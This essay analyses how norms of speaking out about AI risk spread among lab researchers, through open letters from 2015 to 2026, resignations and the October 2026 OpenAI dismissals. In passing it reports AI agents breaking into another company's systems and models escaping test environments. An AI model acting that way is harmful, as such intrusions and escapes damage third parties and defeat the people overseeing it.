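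A similar test on researchers would face two further problems. Thresholds depend on the situation, so investigators would have to measure them separately for each candidate norm. Someone who would sign a letter after ten colleagues had signed might not resign even after a hundred had resigned. People may also act together without responding to one another, as in an example Granovetter borrows from Max Weber, in which pedestrians all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain. A threshold model adds nothing if most people's thresholds are 0 or 100%.

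Even a well-measured threshold does not show that a norm exists. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys who stole cars with their friends because they would have lost status by refusing. Their thresholds were low, although most of them thought stealing was wrong. Similarly, a researcher might start talking about extinction because it has become fashionable, without believing that anyone ought to. An investigator could extend Bicchieri's four-version story to tell these motives apart and measure thresholds in advance. The story would describe groups in which 5%, 10%, 20% and so on of colleagues speak, and respondents would say at which point they would join in. Their answers would give an estimate of *F*, though people do not always predict their own courage accurately.

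## What open letters show

An open letter has a public list of signatures, a fixed text and a known date, so we can compare what people agreed to, how many agreed, and what they stood to lose. We can't see a colleague's threshold for adopting a norm. Seven letters and statements about AI's dangers have attracted wide attention since 2015.

| Letter | Request | Who signed | How many | What signing risked |
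|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Academics, company researchers, public figures | Eventually more than 8,000 | Very little |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Academics, technology executives, the public | Eventually more than 30,000 | Looking alarmist or unrealistic |
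| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Academics, the heads of three frontier labs | More than 350 at launch | Looking alarmist, but in distinguished company |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | AI companies should allow criticism and not retaliate | Current and former lab staff | 13 | Careers, and a dispute with a former employer |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Academics, politicians, celebrities, the public | Eventually more than 100,000 | Little for most people, more for lab staff |
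| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses of their models | Google and OpenAI staff | Over 200 on the first evening, later almost 1,000 | An employer's displeasure |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI development | Frontier-lab staff | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | Depended on the employer |

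The signature totals don't form a trend, because the organisers invited different people. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement, but only employees of frontier AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier". Thirteen signatures from people who might damage their careers by signing are also better evidence of willingness to take a risk than 100,000 from people who mostly work elsewhere.

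The letters also differ in who is supposed to act. In 2015, signatories recommended that researchers themselves study how to keep AI under control. In every later text, signatories asked companies or governments to act, or the world in general to set a priority, so most of the texts show what researchers expect of others rather than of one another. A researcher could sign all six without accepting that researchers ought to work differently.

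### Why people signed the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter asked for a six-month pause, but labs ignored the request and, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out, went on to build substantially more powerful systems.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted the first hundred people listed as signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause and interviewed those who agreed to take part. Many interviewees did not believe that the pause would happen or would achieve much if it did. Relatively few were mainly worried that AI would soon threaten humanity's survival. A more common worry was how fast Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others were competing. Several had signed to draw attention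 to a problem, and a dramatic request was a good way to do that.

The interviewees were early signatories who agreed to talk, and they gave their reasons after the letter had become famous and been criticised. Some may have played down their support for a pause after the call for one had plainly failed. But if even half of them described their reasons accurately, the letter gave readers a false impression of what signatories wanted. A researcher who saw the list and concluded that thousands of colleagues favoured a pause would have overestimated support for one. Open letters can therefore create mistaken beliefs about a group's opinions as well as correct them.

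Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, which proposed no remedy. TIME reported that the most powerful people in AI companies had not signed the pause letter, and that the letter had drawn criticism for proposing something many thought implausible. The heads of three frontier labs signed the new statement. In its introduction, the Center wrote that voicing concern about the most severe risks could be difficult, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Chwe thought collective action needs this kind of knowledge.

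Both letters were strongly worded, but the pause letter asked for a lot, while the extinction statement described a very grave danger and asked for almost nothing. They are evidence about different norms. The extinction statement helps show whether researchers will discuss catastrophe in public, and the pause letter whether they support limits on the pace of development, though Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that the pause letter is only weak evidence of such support.

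### What a signature costs

The 13 signatories of "A Right to Warn" asked AI companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who raised safety concerns. They also asked companies to support a system for anonymous warnings and a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. The New York Post (2024) reported that 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the group said that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

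By July 2026, 330 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", most of them by name. This was probably partly because speaking out had become much less risky. But the 2024 signatories had accused their employer of silencing people, whereas those who signed in 2026 were agreeing with senior managers, since OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed too.

When senior people support an open letter, more staff sign it, but each signature is weaker evidence of concern. In an invented example, half of a lab's staff worry about losing control of AI. If 30% of the worried staff and 3% of the others sign a letter that management dislikes, 91% of the signatories are worried. If the chief executive signs first, and 40% of the worried staff and 20% of the others follow, the letter gets nearly twice as many signatures, but only 67% of the signatories are worried. Someone who saw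 only the signatures could easily think that concern had doubled, though half of the staff are worried in both cases.

Unlike someone who signs by name, an anonymous signatory cannot impress her manager by signing, and she has little to fear from her manager as long as the organisers keep her name secret. Her signature is therefore fairly good evidence of what she believes, much like an answer to a confidential survey, but poor evidence that she would say it in front of her colleagues. Someone also has to check that she exists. People added false names to the pause letter in its first days, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with it. The organisers of both 2026 letters checked who their signatories were.

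### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI feared that their own companies would agree to these uses. They wrote in a letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*).

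In this theory, each company might hold out if it expected its rivals to do the same, but give in if it expected to be the only one refusing. If so, every company could be willing to refuse and still end up agreeing, and a public list of signatories might prevent that. The letter's stated purpose, which Reece (2026) quotes in a blog post, was "to create shared understanding and solidarity".

The theory has two weak points. First, a company that wants the contract regardless of what its rivals do will not change its mind if it learns that they would refuse it. Second, most of the people who signed would not be making the decision. An OpenAI engineer could learn from the list that hundreds of Google staff objected, but would still know little about what Google's executives intended.

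People seem to have joined in stages after the letter came out, and journalists recorded the totals as they rose:

- By 5:30 p.m. in California on Thursday 26 February, it had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios.
- The Decoder soon afterwards put the totals at 175 and nearly 50.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 altogether, almost 400 of them from Google.
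- On 28 February, WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gave figures of 573 and 93.
- Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* almost a thousand.

The list of signatories tripled in about two days. Early signatures may have encouraged later ones, or the news may have taken that long to reach everyone who already agreed. Organisers also need time to verify signatures, so a name may appear on the list some time after the person decided to sign.

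When the list stood at 450, about half of the signatories had given their names. The anonymous signatures showed colleagues how many people agreed, but not who they were. That matters if a researcher's choices depend mainly on a small reference network. She might learn that 50 people at her company had signed without knowing whether they included her manager or anyone she eats lunch with. She could check this on a named list, but a drawback is that she could also see who didn't sign.

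The signatories did not get the united front they wanted. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Fortune reported that Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach to it "safety theater". But some employees of the two rival companies signed a court filing in support of Anthropic's legal case, in a personal capacity. Backing a competitor in court is harder to do casually than adding a name to a website, so the filing is better evidence of commitment than the letter, though weaker evidence than refusing an assignment would be.

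This episode may also reveal little about attitudes toward catastrophic risk. Someone may object to mass surveillance because it threatens civil liberties, without fearing that AI will escape human control. The letter came closest to the norm of refusing unsafe work, but its signatories asked their leaders to refuse the work.

### A thousand names in one day

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The letter begins with the possibility that AI companies are close to automating AI research, which might make systems improve faster than people can understand or control them. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and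 governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

A GitHub user copied the list that day. It had 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

More than a thousand people signed the letter as part of a coordinated effort, and the organisers evidently collected most of the signatures in private before publishing them together. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), Bloomberg had already reported that the letter was circulating. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Sam Altman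 told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

Collecting signatures this way solves the problem of who goes first. Unlike the first rioter, who had to break a window alone, nobody had to be the only person at OpenAI publicly asking for a way to slow down, because hundreds of colleagues were on the list by the time anyone outside could see it. A worried researcher with a threshold of 200 could sign on the first day if the organisers told her that 200 others already had, or if she trusted them to wait until enough people had signed before publishing the list.

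It also hides the evidence that a threshold model needs. If the organisers showed each person the names they already had, there may have been a chain of followers, with one famous scientist bringing in ten colleagues and those ten bringing in fifty. If they approached everyone at once and showed them no names, there was no chain. Both methods could produce the same list of 1,134. The order of the names doesn't help, because the site puts senior people first and nearly all the anonymous signatories last. One well-known OpenAI employee said that he had signed with his real name, but the organisers chose to list him under his online pseudonym, "roon".

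Only people who signed after publication could have been responding to the published list. The total reached 1,224 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives it as 1,324 on 2 August, so about 86% of the signatures by then dated from the first day. The later signatories may include Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Notebookcheck lists both as signatories, but neither appears near the top of the launch-day list, where people of their standing usually do. If so, they may have waited to see who else had signed, or heard about the letter late.

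Under a quarter of signatories withheld their names in July, compared with about half at one point in February. On the launch-day list, roughly a third of Google's signatories were anonymous, as were a quarter of Anthropic's and a sixth of OpenAI's. Anthropic's figure is surprising because its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Perhaps these employees were less worried about their managers than about strangers online or future employers who might disagree.

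Meta's 62 signatories are a change from May 2023, when TIME noted that no Meta employees had signed the extinction statement. They included its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who signed on the day that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly attacked rival labs for their talk of doom. Signing therefore meant disagreeing with him. But Meta's staff had also changed. Dawn Song, who signed as a vice president of AI research at Meta, had signed the extinction statement as a professor of computer science, so in her case Meta had hired someone who was already willing to sign.

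### Strong words or many names

The organisers had to trade off how much the letter said against how many people would sign it. They avoided the words "pause", "slowdown" and "extinction". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague", and suggested that the letter's writers may have been thinking of the unpredictable politics of AI in Washington.

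Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went through the text clause by clause and thought it too soft. It opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement by praising the shorter commute. He thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous in a way that suited everyone, because the public would take it to mean models that sometimes break out of their test environments, while many signatories would mean machines that might replace humanity. He also objected to "security measures" and "strengthen oversight", because they imply that ordinary precautions could contain a superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates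 out of control.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agreed with much of this but still defended the letter. He preferred Soares's sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He accepted that the phrase about emerging risks was deliberately ambiguous. He thought the letter was on the "Pareto frontier" of wording and signatures, meaning that it could not have said more without losing support.

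Suppose that at one company 900 people would sign a request for tools that might be used to slow AI down, 350 would sign a promise to slow down if rivals did, and 80 would sign a demand to stop immediately. All three texts are on the frontier, since each gets as many signatures as its wording allows. Mowshowitz could then be right that the organisers wasted nothing, even if Soares is right that they should have picked the second text. They disagree about whether many signatures on a cautious statement do more good than fewer signatures on a frank one.

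The published list of signatories shows how many people accepted the letter's text, but not whether they would have accepted a different one. However, 70 signatories explained why they signed in public comments on launch day, and their comments suggest that fewer people would have signed if the letter had asked for more.

- Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful. He signed because, if somebody was going to attempt it, he wanted them to have planned it first.
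- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".
- Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement "conflicted" because he distrusts governments with powerful technology and opposes regulation that protects established companies.
- Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing the frontier would mean.
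- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think that the current pace was dangerous yet.

Dawn Song supported building the capacity to pace development, but called pacing itself "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and said it might never be necessary.

Others would have signed something much stronger. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near term. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Signatories who could accept nothing stronger had signed the same sentence as people who considered it the bare minimum. It is fair to count them all as supporters of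 building the tools, but it would be a serious mistake to count them all as supporters of a slowdown.

Many readers probably made that mistake. CNN made it in the headline of a report that ABC11 also ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Yet Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". That was also too sweeping, given what Carroll and Clyde wrote. A lab employee who saw only the headline would have overestimated how many colleagues wanted to slow down, as readers of the pause letter may have done in 2023.

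Ambiguous wording limits how much common knowledge an open letter can create. People who sign a clear sentence can learn what the other signatories accept, but if they sign one that means one thing to Sawyer and another to Clyde, they learn only that everyone accepted the wording. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped for more. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in both China and the United States, realise that the others want to slow down too, but the text he signed makes a weaker claim. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more exact. He signed because the text "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which it does seem to have done.

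A cautious letter might make a bolder one easier. If 330 people at OpenAI have asked for a brake, either by name or with a verified anonymous signature, it is less daring to ask someone to use it next time. But a mild letter may use up the public's attention and leave people thinking that the problem is being handled, as Soares fears. The best test would be to offer the same employees several sentences of increasing strength and let each person sign as many as they wished. That would show how quickly support falls as the wording gets stronger, which organisers now have to guess.

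### What colleagues can learn from a list

People can learn about one another's views even from an ambiguous list of signatories. Before 28 July, a Google engineer who worried about automated AI research may have known what her own team thought but very little about what anyone at Meta thought. Afterwards she could look up who had signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he was glad to see "consensus across labs". This is an empirical expectation forming in public, although "consensus" is a generous word, since the signatories were a small minority of each company's staff.

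A list of signatures shows only the minimum support for a letter. At least 533 Anthropic employees were willing to be counted as supporters of the text, but those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been on holiday, disliked petitions, or not been invited. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If so, the list is better evidence of what leading researchers will say in public than of what a typical employee will.

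Normative expectations are harder to find in the letter, because hardly any of the 70 comments say what researchers themselves ought to do. Most commenters wanted governments to coordinate or companies to stop racing. Schulman came fairly close to doing so when he said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Mathieu Lariviere of Meta was one of the few to address individuals, writing that each has a responsibility to uphold the right development of AI. Most signatories may believe that their colleagues ought to speak up or turn down dangerous work, but they did not say so here. To find out whether the letter changed such beliefs, an investigator would have had to ask employees in early July what they thought their colleagues expected of them, and again in August.

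Signing an open letter also doesn't show what someone will do at work. Nicholas Joseph leads the team that trains the base models behind Anthropic's Claude. In his comment, he said that AI systems were doing more of this work every month, that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society, and that it seemed wise to be able to slow down. Meanwhile, his team's job was to train the next model. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought it absurd for company leaders to hold this kind of position: "It is their company. They could just stop."

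The signatories answered this in the letter, writing that no company can easily slow down while its rivals continue. A conditional follower would behave this way. She would keep working, support a rule that binds everyone, and slow down once she believed enough others would. But someone who never intended to slow down could sign the same letter and give the same reason. The two would act differently only if the rivals agreed to slow down too, and as of July 2026 nobody had yet built the tools that would let rivals check whether the others were complying.

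## What resignations and dismissals signal

Someone who resigns over safety concerns gives up a salary and often company shares, so outsiders have more reason to believe she is sincere than if she had only signed an open letter. But she also loses access to unreleased models and daily contact with colleagues she might have persuaded.

### Why a sacrifice persuades

In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, employers can infer from a degree that a worker is able because studying is easier for able people. A resignation can similarly separate the worried from the unworried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that anyone who leaves with a warning gains publicity worth 2, and that a researcher who truly fears catastrophe also gains 5 from no longer contributing to it. If leaving means giving up something worth 1, both she and an attention-seeker will go, and observers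 will learn little. If it means giving up 4, only she will go. If it means giving up 10, neither will, so staying doesn't prove that someone is unworried.

In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a related idea about how people decide whose beliefs to adopt. Because people can claim beliefs they don't hold, learners look for "credibility-enhancing displays", acts that a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief. Someone who says a strange mushroom is safe becomes more convincing by eating it. He loses nothing if he is right, so the act needs to be a sacrifice only for someone who is pretending. Likewise, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years may not much mind giving up shares that vest over four years.

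By the same logic, people who say that AI might kill everyone but keep building it weaken their own warning. Observers may decide they are exaggerating, even if they stayed because they think they can make the work safer. The choice to leave or stay is evidence of how sincere people are, not of whether they are right about the risk.

### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and complain first. The possibility of exit can make managers listen, but exit also weakens voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school declines, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may be the ones who move their children to private schools.

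Quiet exits can remove the few people at an AI lab who are willing to speak up first. Even a researcher who resigns in public can do so only once, while one who stays can object at every weekly meeting.

Hirschman also considered organisations that harm people outside them. A parent can escape bad teaching by changing schools, but a researcher who leaves a lab is still just as exposed to a rogue AI. Leaving then makes most sense as a way to fight the organisation from outside. Thinking of officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War, Hirschman also noticed that dissenters may feel less able to leave as an organisation's conduct gets worse, because they believe it would be worse still without them. This reasoning can justify staying however dangerous the organisation becomes.

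### From Hinton to the OpenAI departures

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI risk. He put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). At 75, he had little career left to sacrifice, so his warning was credible mainly because it counted against his own life's work. No wave of resignations followed at Google.

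A year later, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had jointly led the Superalignment team. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) described the team as dedicated to making sure the company's products did not destroy humanity. Sutskever left without publicly criticising OpenAI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025), and joined Anthropic within weeks. A rival's job offer makes leaving less of a sacrifice, which weakens it as a signal, but it also lets the person go on speaking from inside a lab.

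Some former employees stayed silent because of their contracts. That month Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign non-disparagement agreements could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. The terms had made Kokotajlo's refusal an unusually strong signal, but they had also made other people's silence hard to interpret, because people who had signed and people who had no complaint both stayed quiet.

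Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he thought the company was not ready for what it was trying to build. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left, and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. OpenAI broke up both the Superalignment team and Brundage's team when their leaders left, so it lost two groups whose job was to raise such problems, although the leaders may have left because they could see that their teams were losing support.

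### February and September 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI with an essay in the New York Times. According to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), she objected to the company's advertising plans, which she thought were incompatible with safe AI that serves its users. Her exit is evidence of conscience about one's work, but not of a fear of extinction. Both gave up research jobs, though it is unclear how much money they left behind. Neither resignation seems to have led current colleagues to speak out as Jacob Coxon's did seven months later.

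Coxon had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), although Nolan (2026) gave the day as Monday in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

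He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, when the company was planning a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he probably wasn't trying to raise their price, since he accused OpenAI as well. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was about where the pressure to race would lead.

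Two current Anthropic employees then supported parts of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

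Lichtenberg counts Joe Benton as a third Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, but Benton had already left the safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explains that he had meant to write about his decision at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away.

According to Lichtenberg, Sharma's announcement got about 1 million views in 48 hours, Leike's in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Coxon's got more than 100 million within days. Coxon's financial sacrifice can't explain much of this difference, because his post had already passed 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up the shares. Hubinger had also replied by then, though colleagues could have worked out from Coxon's start date that nothing had vested.

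What he said probably mattered more to his colleagues. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Anthropic's staff knew whether that was true of them, and if they had all kept quiet, readers might have taken their silence for a denial. If he had only warned that the world was in peril, nobody in particular would have been expected to confirm it. After Hubinger and Marks answered in public, every Anthropic employee could see that two senior colleagues held this belief, and that others had seen their answers too.

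The public was also readier to listen in September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents and the publication of "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg adds that opposition to data centres had become widespread, with 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saying it was not good to build them rapidly. Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites Kuran and Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. Having an audience a hundred times larger than Sharma's doesn't make Coxon's warning more credible.

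David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI on 3 October in an essay in The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After that long, he probably gave up more in future pay than in unvested shares. Robinson argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety practices.

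If Coxon started a cascade, it led people to speak out rather than leave. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, Benton had resigned before Coxon, and Robinson had his own reasons, based on years of work at a different company. The evidence so far suggests that those who left decided independently. Refusing or leaving unsafe work may therefore still be a personal moral rule for those who follow it, even though whether researchers talk about the danger has begun to depend on what their colleagues say.

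### Three dismissals and two accounts

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and wrote that the company suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

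OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not publish the details.

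The day before, the researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give a different explanation in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He told his followers on X that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way.
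- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He says that senior people knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

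All three deny leaking a story to The Information about AI systems that would be harder to monitor. They say it damaged their own work.

Both sides seem to agree that Korbak talked to METR and that Balesni shared material outside the company. They disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether anyone broke them, and why OpenAI fired people instead of giving a warning. Balesni believes that the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation's findings. There may have been a real breach of confidentiality even if managers also wanted to get rid of awkward employees.

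A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after checking it for anything sensitive. OpenAI disputed his account. In both cases, the alleged offence involved asking outside experts for help, which is normal in university research but can easily break a company's secrecy rules.

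### What a dismissal does to those who stay

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left people they used to work with "afraid to speak". This could happen even if OpenAI was fully justified in firing them, because employees respond to what they believe the reason was.

Suppose an engineer wants to ask METR about a worrying test result. Asking is worth 20 to her, and keeping her job is worth 500 (these numbers are also invented). If she puts the chance of dismissal at 2%, her expected loss is 10, so she asks. If the firings lead her to raise that estimate to 10%, her expected loss is 50, so she keeps quiet. She might still ask if enough colleagues were asking too, since OpenAI could hardly fire them all, but her threshold has risen, so she would need to see many more of them ask first, even though she is as worried about the result as before.

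Uncertainty about the rules can deter employees from more than the conduct that OpenAI punished. If the company had published a rule against sending internal documents to outsiders, a careful employee could obey it and still phone METR. But the three researchers say everyone has to guess what is allowed, and a cautious person will then avoid even contact that might be permitted. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

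The evidence that people at OpenAI are more afraid is thin and comes mainly from the three fired researchers, who know their former colleagues well but have an interest in how the public sees the firings. Some of the fear may be older, since Kokotajlo had already described a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks in August 2024. Dismissals can also backfire on an employer. These gave three previously little-known researchers a national audience and led OpenAI to state publicly that it does not fire people for speaking out, which its remaining staff can quote back to it. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's employees before and after the firings would have shown which effect was larger.

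### Bengio's call and the case for staying

On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once played down his colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

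In Bicchieri's terms, Bengio was trying to create a normative expectation. Many lab researchers learned their trade from him or his papers, so he may belong to their reference network in a way that a politician does not. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he was recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

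Bengio accepts that researchers have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. The dismissed researchers' careers illustrate this. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular and which 394 OpenAI employees had endorsed by October. Korbak helped METR investigate an incident that outsiders could not have examined without the company's cooperation. Benton reports another argument from his former colleagues, who fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

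That argument is strongest for someone doing safety work that nobody else would do, and weakest for someone whose main job is making models more capable. It is also hard for insiders to disprove, which makes it a good candidate for Hirschman's trap. Coxon described colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and felt the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Some of them thought there was a decent chance the whole thing would spiral out of control.

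Benton's own choice falls between the two positions. He was leaving Anthropic to join METR, where he could still examine the companies' systems without helping to build them. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what the companies are doing. Few people can make the same move, and it works only as long as companies give evaluators access.

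Leaving one at a time is also a weak form of pressure. OpenAI's staff applied much more in November 2023, when over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired. The board agreed to his return within days. The threat worked because it was collective and conditional, and because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Bengio asked each reader to decide alone. A pledge to resign only if, say, 200 colleagues did too would spare people from going first, much as collecting signatures privately did for the July letter.

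### The departures nobody announces

The named cases are the ones that made the news, so they are a poor guide to how many people leave over safety concerns. They omit people who quietly move to a university for safety reasons. They also omit the many who leave for ordinary reasons, such as higher pay, and without counting those departures we can't tell whether safety researchers are leaving unusually fast.

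The best-known attrition figure comes from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune (2024) that the company had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. If his estimate was right, the group had lost nearly half its members, far more than the handful who resigned in public. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, but he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

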